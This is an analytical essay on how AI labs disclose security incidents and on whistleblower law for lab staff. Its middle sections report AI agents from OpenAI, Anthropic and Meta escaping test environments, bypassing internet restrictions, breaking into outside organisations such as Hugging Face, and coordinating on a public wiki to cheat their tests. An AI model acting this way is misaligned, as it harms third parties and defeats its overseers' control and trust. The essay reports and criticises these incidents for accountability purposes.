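Cathedral Systems' entry into Anthropic's systems is the closest known parallel to the 2023 breach. Former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a defunct US government body set up to cut spending, founded the start-up in 2026. Cathedral was taking part in a bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that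 Cathedral had also accessed contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, but no source code or model weights.

Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, according to the business site Inc. Russia, which summarised a Washington Post article. The Post published the article on 26 October, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, so Anthropic had known for about three weeks when the public found out. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the start-up reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

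Anthropic also told federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. This is the clearest difference from OpenAI's conduct in 2023, but its significance depends on when Anthropic told them, which UA.News does not report. Cathedral's report was circulating inside the government, and three federal agencies had recently hired the start-up for cybersecurity work. Anthropic may have gone to officials on its own initiative or told them something they had already heard.

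Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the breach was. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Both have money at stake, since Cathedral sells security services to the government and Anthropic had filed to go public only hours before the news broke, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, studied the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its software suppliers better.

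Anthropic had a good reason to keep quiet at first, because the flaws were in business software that many other companies use. It kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed the fixes. After that, a short notice would have endangered nobody. We can't tell whether Anthropic was preparing one when the Post published its article.

### Insiders and the FBI

In two cases, a lab called in law enforcement over an employee suspected of spying or theft. One case involved the Google engineer Linwei Ding, who uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his personal accounts between May 2022 and May 2023, a period that overlaps with the OpenAI forum breach. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that Google did not confront him until December 2023. Ding told an internal investigator that he had uploaded files as evidence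 of his work and had no plans to leave Google.

Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google soon learned that he had presented his own company to investors at a conference in China. Federal agents searched his home and account, and arrested him in March 2024. A Google spokesperson said in Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* that the company had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement". A jury later found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

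Ding's first explanation suggested that he was keeping a record of his own work. If Google had accepted it, as OpenAI's executives accepted that their hacker was a private individual, it might have missed the Chinese companies behind the theft. But Google knew Ding's name and could watch what he did next, an advantage OpenAI may not have had in 2023.

The other case involves Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, employees found it on 30 September 2026 behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed research and product plans. OpenAI later determined it had been there for about two days. The company contacted the FBI, which arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and the Justice Department made the charges public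 four days later. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, but this leaves open whether anyone heard the recordings.

The public waited 13 days for this news, and the delay was useful. According to the criminal complaint, Alfozan went back to the room on 5 October and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left in another room. If OpenAI had announced its discovery on 1 October, he probably would not have returned to the room or left the bag.

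Both companies went to law enforcement, although neither theft is known to have involved customer data. OpenAI's decision to do so in 2026 is therefore a good argument against its decision not to in 2023. But insider cases are easier to report, because a company that suspects its own employee needs law enforcement's power to search a home. OpenAI may also have become more willing to call the FBI as its technology became more valuable.

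### When a lab's own agents break in

In several incidents in 2026, AI labs were responsible for the intrusion rather than the victims of it. Their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Because the victim in these cases is another organisation, it may have evidence of the intrusion from the start.

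Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems and that it suspected an AI agent. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. According to its later technical report, OpenAI had discovered this on 20 July, which would mean it told the public within a day. But outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another and about 700 had taken part in the attack, far more than OpenAI's first statements had suggested.

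OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. Its agents first got past the company's internet restrictions on 26 May, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued each time. If staff had investigated those alarms fully, OpenAI might have had a smaller incident to disclose, or none.

OpenAI handled another incident worse. For about two months, its agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site that anyone can edit, to swap tips on cheating in their tests. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by agents, and about half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI.

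The researchers also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors from web addresses linked to OpenAI viewed the site. They took this as a sign that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. The evidence is circumstantial, but OpenAI's statement did not say what the company had known or when. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived.

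Anthropic was more forthcoming about its own agents, disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a security test, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, which had given the model internet access. Nairametrics describes this both as a disclosure by Meta and as a spokesperson's confirmation, so it is unclear whether Meta was the first to make the incident public.

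### Do labs wait until an outsider has the evidence?

The table includes the 2023 breach for comparison, as well as a 2025 case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies.

| Case | Taken or harmed | Who found it | Who told the public first | How long the lab had known | Authorities told? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
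| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Design details | Not known | New York Times | About 15 months | No |
| Google engineer, 2023 | Files on AI infrastructure | Google | Justice Department | About 3 months | Yes |
| Misuse of Claude, 2025 | Data from some of the targets | Anthropic | Wall Street Journal and Anthropic | About 2 months | Yes |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Customers' contact details | Mixpanel | OpenAI | 1 day after receiving the data | Not known |
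| Hacktron, 2026 | Staff accounts and code | Hacktron | Hacktron | Nearly 8 weeks | Not known |
| Recording device, 2026 | Possibly executives' conversations | OpenAI staff | Justice Department | 13 days | Yes |
| Cathedral, 2026 | Slack messages, staff and customer records | Cathedral and Anthropic | Washington Post | About 3 weeks | Yes, date unknown |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Learned its role afterwards | Not known |
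| German wiki, 2026 | The wiki's pages | Not known | Reuters | Weeks, according to employees | Yes, in the EU, date unknown |
| Anthropic's agents, 2026 | Three organisations' systems | Not known | Anthropic | Not known | Not known |
| Meta's agent, 2026 | One organisation's systems | Not known | Unclear | Not known | Not known |

In the Hacktron, Cathedral, Hugging Face and German wiki cases, the lab only confirmed what an outsider had already published. These four cases and Mixpanel fit a cynical reading of the table, that labs disclose an incident only when someone outside already holds the evidence, but the four are better described as confirmations than as disclosures.

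Outside evidence was not enough to make a lab disclose an incident, either. Hacktron had proof for nearly eight weeks before OpenAI's customers heard anything. The agents' messages on the German wiki were public, and the wiki's moderators started deleting them in June. The 2023 hacker also had evidence of the forum breach but had good reason not to publish it. Disclosure seems to depend on whether the outsider is willing to talk.

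The misuse of Claude does not fit the claim. Anthropic says it noticed the activity on its own in September 2025, spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published a detailed account that November. The hackers had misused Anthropic's product but stolen nothing from the company, and the story also advertised the product's capabilities. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) described "a little bit of bragging" in the announcement. A lab has more reason to publicise a case like this than a theft of its own research.

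Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July doesn't fit well either, since no victim or newspaper is known to have reported the break-ins first. It came nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, when reporters and officials were already asking what other labs' agents had done. The three organisations might also have found traces of the break-ins in their own records. Anthropic deserves credit for speaking first, though OpenAI's admission of something worse probably made that easier.

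OpenAI's later notices are another exception. By 26 September it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Some of these organisations may not have known about the activity. But OpenAI started the review behind these notices after Hugging Face's announcement, so an outsider's evidence about one incident may have led OpenAI to disclose many others.

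The insider cases partly fit the claim. Google and OpenAI both went to law enforcement even though, as far as is known, no outsider was about to expose the thefts. The public later learned of them from prosecutors, who by then had the evidence. The claim therefore explains public disclosure much better than it explains confidential reports.

None of the exceptions is a theft of the lab's own secrets. In every case in the table where someone accessed a lab's code, research or internal discussions, either someone outside the lab told the public first or prosecutors announced charges. Two smaller incidents at Anthropic follow the same pattern. In March 2026 the source code of its coding agent leaked, which the company attributed to "human error, not a security breach", according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. In April the company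 said it was investigating a report that someone had gained access to its unreleased model Mythos through a supplier, according to The Owner's *Hackers Breach Elite Cyber Model Ahead Of White House Meeting* (2026). The Owner is a minor site, so its report deserves little weight.

### How labs explain their delays

OpenAI gave two reasons for not announcing the wiki incident. It considered the incident an example of misalignment, where an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and said it had already disclosed similar ones. It also argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

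The similarity to earlier cases is a poor reason for silence, because the people who ran the wiki were different victims and had their own interest in knowing who was filling their site with messages. A company can write to a website's owner without waiting for a disclosure standard, though the lack of one makes it harder to decide which of many small failures to announce publicly. OpenAI said it would publish its own framework for reporting these incidents. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing laws should cover such incidents.

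OpenAI has also pointed to the size of its review. It is searching about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026), and had said the search would take months. That justifies not having a complete count, but not withholding incidents it has already confirmed. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it sent the notices before finishing the review.

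Lawyers may have other reasons to delay disclosure. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced growing legal risks from its agents' activities after it had alerted the organisations. A possible victim learns from the notice whom to sue, so a lab that warns people promptly can face more lawsuits than one that says nothing, at least until someone reveals that it kept quiet.

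The delays over the recording device and the software flaws are easier to defend, because secrecy protected an investigation or other companies' systems. But once the police have made an arrest or the supplier has repaired its software, the lab can no longer use those reasons to justify silence.

### The incidents that nobody can count

A serious weakness of all these comparisons is that they can include only incidents that became public. Any theft that a lab has kept secret is missing from the table.

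Suppose two labs each have ten incidents that outsiders have evidence of, and all ten become public. The first lab has two other incidents and announces both. The second has ten others, announces two and hides eight. The public sees twelve incidents at each lab, ten of them with outside evidence, and cannot tell which lab is hiding some. The table could therefore describe labs that hide almost nothing or labs that hide a great deal.

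The bias is probably worse for thefts of ideas, which rarely leave traces outside the lab, than for break-ins by agents at other companies. This could explain why the public heard about several agent incidents within a few months but did not hear about the forum breach for fifteen months. The table therefore does not show that agents break into other organisations more often than spies get into labs.

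The public knew of only a few incidents involving OpenAI's agents before the company sent warnings to more than 100 organisations. Many of the incidents behind these warnings may have been trivial, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack is still the most severe it has found. But even a large number of minor incidents would show that the news had covered only a small share of the total.

It is sometimes unclear whether a lab has failed to disclose an incident, because nobody has identified whose agents were involved. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the AI research firm Transluce that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The agents' methods resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but Transluce was not confident enough to attribute these attempts to the company. Canada said there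 was no sign that the attempts had succeeded.

### What members of Congress asked

Members of Congress tried to get the missing numbers directly from OpenAI. On 10 August 2026, Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 colleagues wrote to Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack. They asked OpenAI to release its logs and to answer 23 questions by 24 August (Casar, 2026).

Several of the members' questions went beyond that attack. They asked how often in the past year an agent inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government body, an affected outsider or the public. They also asked whether agents had breached any other companies, and which internal rules determine when OpenAI tells law enforcement about an incident. The question about law enforcement would have been just as relevant in 2023.

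The letter also drew on evidence from other outsiders. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, revealed that agents running on an OpenAI model took two unauthorised actions involving real outside accounts and services. The security company Irregular had found a separate incident while testing OpenAI's models. OpenAI published a post about these outside tests the same day.

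OpenAI answered the letter on 31 August, a week late. It referred the members to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and a review by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) replied on 2 September that this was "insufficient". OpenAI had not released the logs or said how many times its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. A footnote mentioned earlier activities in May and June but did not describe them. Casar had also asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the attack, and OpenAI named none in its answer.

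Casar also objected to the outside review. OpenAI had chosen the investigators and given them six days of supervised access, and they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the agents' use of message boards from May onwards and a reported compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. The review still showed that the attack was much larger than OpenAI had first suggested, but because it covered only those dates, it could not establish how many other incidents there had been.

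OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident within days of Casar's reply. Representative Pat Ryan, who had signed the August letter, wrote that he and Casar had asked OpenAI about similar cases and that it had refused to answer. The members should have taken the refusal as a sign of bad news, as economists reason about silent sellers, and they would have been right. They could only ask for answers, but Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won a House majority in November.

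Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory reporting. The known facts fit his suspicion, since OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission and European law can require such reports. The facts are also consistent with OpenAI reporting it only after Reuters published the story. The date the Commission received the report would show which explanation is correct.

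## Can employees bring out a breach that a company keeps quiet?

The public learned of the forum breach from two people, possibly employees, who spoke to The New York Times long after OpenAI had told its staff. An employee who wanted to act sooner could have gone to a manager, the board, an authority or the press. Anyone who did so risked losing their job or valuable shares, or being sued, and the law protected them only in some cases.

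### The routes open in 2023

A manager was the easiest person for an employee to approach but probably the least useful, because OpenAI's managers already knew about the breach. An employee could still have argued for better security or a call to the FBI.

The directors also knew about the breach and could have ordered a report. But Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a formal warning for showing some of them his security memo. An employee who feared the same treatment needed a way to speak up anonymously, and OpenAI did not always provide one. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises a Washington Post report that staff had no confidential way to share information with investigators during the investigation that followed the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman.

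California law should have protected an OpenAI employee who reported the hacker to the FBI. OpenAI's silence was probably lawful, so an employee could not have reported the company for breaking a disclosure law, but the break-in itself was a crime. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to punish workers for giving a law enforcement agency information that they reasonably believe reveals a violation of the law. In *Cardenas v. Fanaian* (2015), a California appeal court applied this to a report of a crime that was not the employer's. A dental worker had lost her job after telling the police that her ring had disappeared at work and that she suspected a colleague.

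The statute, however, lets employers act against workers who reveal trade secrets, so the employee would have had to describe the break-in without describing the stolen designs. The statute also would not have covered a complaint that OpenAI's security was weak, unless the weakness broke some law. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, had a stronger basis when he complained to US authorities in 2022. Unlike OpenAI in early 2023, Twitter had public shareholders and a binding agreement with the Federal Trade Commission about its security, so he could present poor security as a breach of the law.

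Going to the press was the only route that could inform the public directly, and it was the most dangerous for employees. Section 1102.5 does not cover disclosures to reporters, so OpenAI could have dismissed an employee for breaching confidentiality, whatever her motives.

### Exit agreements and equity

Former OpenAI employees had no job to lose, but many still had shares. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, and its documents gave it the right to cancel vested equity, or shares a worker had already earned. Vox obtained and published these agreements that month, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024).

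OpenAI also controlled when people could sell their shares. There was no public market for them, so holders usually had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy shares from current and former staff. If OpenAI left a former employee out of the offer, she would still own her shares but might be unable to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. According to Quartz, he wrote that he had given up his equity so he could criticise the company openly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of that equity at nearly $2 million and says OpenAI backed down once the press covered the story.

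Altman said that OpenAI had never used its right to cancel vested equity, but the right could still keep people quiet. If someone with $2 million in shares thinks speaking out carries a 5% chance of losing them, the expected cost is $100,000, and the speaker usually gains nothing.

The exit agreements only partly explain why the breach stayed secret. Most people who heard about it in April 2023 still worked at OpenAI and were bound instead by a duty of confidentiality. That duty remained when OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms in May 2024. The Times published its story less than two months later. The change may have encouraged its sources to talk, but it is not publicly known whether either had signed an exit agreement.

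### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
- It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
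- It will let staff raise these concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name.

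The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. The forum breach, which became public a month later, is a good example. The second principle would have let an OpenAI employee anonymously ask a regulator to look into it. Under the fourth, she could have gone public if nothing happened. But the signatories did not specify how long an employee must wait before the process counts as having failed, so she and the company could disagree about whether she had gone public too soon.

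### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers had alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged workers from talking to federal regulators. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) quotes their request that the commissioners "immediately approve an investigation".

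An SEC rule prohibits hindering anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing workers give up whistleblower rewards. The SEC does not appear to have announced any result in OpenAI's case.

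The complaint was about the agreements, so it would have only indirectly helped someone who knew about the forum breach. If OpenAI had assured investors that nobody had stolen its technology, an employee could have reported that assurance to the SEC as possible fraud. But neither the Times nor Reuters reports what OpenAI told investors, and the employee would have had a much weaker case if the company had simply said nothing.

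### What senators asked and OpenAI changed

On 22 July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office (2024) published, they cited the Times story and asked how OpenAI would prevent criminals and foreign adversaries from stealing its models or research. They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and whether OpenAI itself had the whistleblower channels and rules against retaliation that it required of its suppliers. They did not ask why OpenAI had not told the FBI about the breach.

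The senators also wanted OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to remove any other terms that could penalise critics, such as by excluding them from tender offers. Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the whistleblowers who had complained to the SEC, said the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on staff.

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa wrote separately at the start of August to ask how often employees had tried to raise concerns with federal authorities and whether the SEC was investigating the company. His staff had asked OpenAI for its employee agreements twice in July but received none, according to a Washington Post story in the Portland Press Herald.

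OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had voided the non-disparagement terms "for all current and former employees". However, OpenAI's message to former employees in May, reported by CNBC, made an exception for agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. In its reply to the five senators, the company said that more than 100 outside experts had helped assess the risks of its latest model. The Post story does not mention an answer to their question about staff concerns over cybersecurity.

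These changes meant that a former employee no longer had to choose between criticising OpenAI and keeping her shares, and a current one could point to a written policy if she went to the FBI. But the changes did not let her take confidential information to a newspaper, so a breach could still stay secret if the authorities did nothing.

Staff had already forced a company to correct itself. In another letter to Altman, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote that Microsoft had denied testing GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it, but reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee reported the test.

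### The warnings before the agents' attacks

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of new models. Staff raised such concerns repeatedly over several months, according to Enikos, a Greek news site that summarised the Times's report. Some warnings were about flaws in the software that OpenAI used to manage security. The employees said executives dismissed some of their questions and answered others far too late.

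Other staff had seen signs of trouble. An internal team noticed when the agents first reached the open internet in May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, quotes an OpenAI staff member who told Time magazine after the attack that internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while".

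None of this reached the public before Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI's August reply to members of Congress did not mention the employees' warnings either, the members said in a later letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

The employees had noticed a real weakness and told the right people. At the time, they knew only that monitoring was poor, and staff at a large company give many warnings that come to nothing, so the case for going to an authority was less clear than it seems in hindsight.

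### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that its investigation had found more than the three had admitted in an open letter.

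According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, which had reviewed the Hugging Face attack with METR. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

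The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives and were not the source of a recent press leak.

OpenAI may have evidence that it has chosen not to publish. The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking, because people also use them to protect legitimate conversations. As in Aschenbrenner's case, the company says an employee mishandled information, the employee says he was punished for giving a warning, and outsiders can't check either account.

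Even if the dismissals were justified, OpenAI's vague explanation may deter other staff from revealing a breach. Employees who don't know which conversations broke the rules can protect themselves only by avoiding all contact with outsiders. If this halved each person's chance of revealing a breach, the chance of exposure in the earlier 500-person example would fall from about 39% to 22%.

Twenty House Democrats asked Altman on 29 October to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

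Meta faces a similar accusation. In his office's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), Senator Chuck Grassley repeats an allegation that Meta dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they had cooperated with his committee. If this is true, even a confidential disclosure to Congress did not protect them from dismissal.

### A security memo under today's law

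Suppose a researcher at a leading AI lab in San Francisco learns that a hacker has taken design details from a staff forum and that the lab has not reported the breach to any authority. She gives the board a memo arguing that the lab's security is too weak to stop a foreign state. When nothing changes, she sends the memo to an authority, and the lab then fires her.

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI labs since January 2026, but it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A security engineer might qualify, but a researcher who only heard about the breach at a staff meeting probably would not.

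Even if she qualified, her protection would depend on what her memo reported. SB 53 protects a report that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people. The theft of design notes is very unlikely to meet this threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues criticise as too high. But SB 53 also protects reports that a lab has broken SB 53 itself, which a large lab does if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. That framework has to cover how the lab secures unreleased model weights. The researcher would be much safer if her memo showed that the lab had broken its promises about protecting weights, but she would probably have no protection under SB 53 if it covered only the forum.

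The law protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority or a person with authority over the employee. A director may count as such a person, but a court would have to decide. A large lab must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and show their reports to its directors at least once a quarter. She could have used that channel to reach the board without going around her managers.

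SB 53 also makes it easier to challenge a dismissal. The employee has to show that her report contributed to it, and the lab then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A lab would find this hard to prove if it had chosen a harsher penalty because she had already been warned for going to the board.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, including data protection and the security of computer networks. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. Workers need only reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report internally or go straight to an authority. If an employer penalizes them after they report, it has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

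If the researcher worked in Dublin, she might argue that the hacker had read personal information about staff and that the lab should have told the data protection authority. A memo only about stolen design details would be harder to fit into any area the directive covers. If she worked in San Francisco, she could still send information to an EU authority, but the authority could probably do little to get her job back.

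The directive can also protect her if she goes to the press. She generally has to report to an authority first and wait up to three months, or six in some cases, for it to act. She can go public sooner if the danger is imminent or if an authority is likely to ignore her or expose her to retaliation.

Senator Grassley's federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fit her memo best. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability", such as a lapse that could lead to the theft of AI technology. She would need only a reasonable belief that the vulnerability existed. The bill would also cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if the lab had broken no law.

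But the bill has not become law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it quickly in the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. By late November, the House version had not had a markup, the committee session in which members amend a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate voted in July against starting debate on that bill. If neither measure passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

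| Law | Memo to the board | Same memo to an authority | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's general statute, in force since before 2023 | Protected if it reveals a violation of the law | Protected if it reports the break-in and contains no trade secrets | Weak security is often legal |
| SB 53 | Probably protected if it shows that the lab broke its promises about weights | The same, for the Attorney General or a federal authority | Covers only some employees |
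| EU directive | Protected if she works in the EU and reasonably suspects a breach of EU law | The same | May not cover a theft of ideas |
| Federal bill | Protected | Protected | Not yet law |

### How often employees expose wrongdoing

The best-known evidence comes from fraud at listed companies. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

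Financial rewards seem to make employees much more likely to reveal fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

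These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same researchers, estimates that only about a third of frauds come out. The estimate relies on the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to change auditors and brought them unusually close scrutiny. If employees reveal 17% of the third that come out, they reveal only about 6% of all frauds. This rough calculation combines two different samples, but it suggests that a company can often count on its staff to stay silent.

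Internal reports are much more common. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly 2 million of them from more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with substantially more reports (one standard deviation) later had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements. This may be because well-run companies encourage more reports, but the result gives managers little reason to treat complaints as a sign of disloyalty.

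An AI lab's staff may be less likely to expose a theft of its secrets than a fraud, because the company is the victim of the theft and hasn't cheated anybody. On the other hand, frauds usually involve a small group, while OpenAI told its whole staff about the forum breach.

The federal bill would protect whistleblowers but not pay them, so the evidence on rewards suggests that it would have less effect than a law that did both. An employee could already seek a reward under the False Claims Act if a lab broke security promises in a federal contract. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket maker, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a case under that act over claims that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to the government. Its former cybersecurity director, who had brought the case, received $2.61 million. The forum breach is not known to have involved any such contract.

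### Would whistleblowers give away the secrets?

A company can reasonably object that someone who exposes a theft may make it worse, for example by describing the stolen methods to a reporter or revealing a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. A lab also has to be able to investigate leaks, and if anyone could escape discipline by claiming to be a whistleblower, a spy could too.

The "right to warn" signatories accepted much of this. They agreed that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily and should start with an anonymous internal or official process, if an adequate one exists. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. The breach of OpenAI's forum was confidential in April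 2023, but knowing about it would not have helped anyone build GPT-4.

Saunders's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle what to do about security flaws. Telling the press that a staff forum still accepts stolen passwords, for example, would help a hacker get in, even though it would not help a rival copy a model. An employee should therefore keep the details of an unfixed flaw out of the press, even if those details are not trade secrets.

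An authority can safely receive much more detail than the public can. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Theft by a hacker is such a violation, so the act should protect an employee who reports it this way. Confidential reporting also makes it harder for spies to pose as whistleblowers, since a foreign government gains nothing when its agent gives documents to the FBI.

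These are good reasons to go to an authority first, but not to forbid employees from ever going to the press. An agency may not act on a report, and it may have no power to make the company disclose the breach if the law did not require disclosure. The EU's approach handles this better than the open letter because it gives the authority a deadline and then lets the employee speak publicly.

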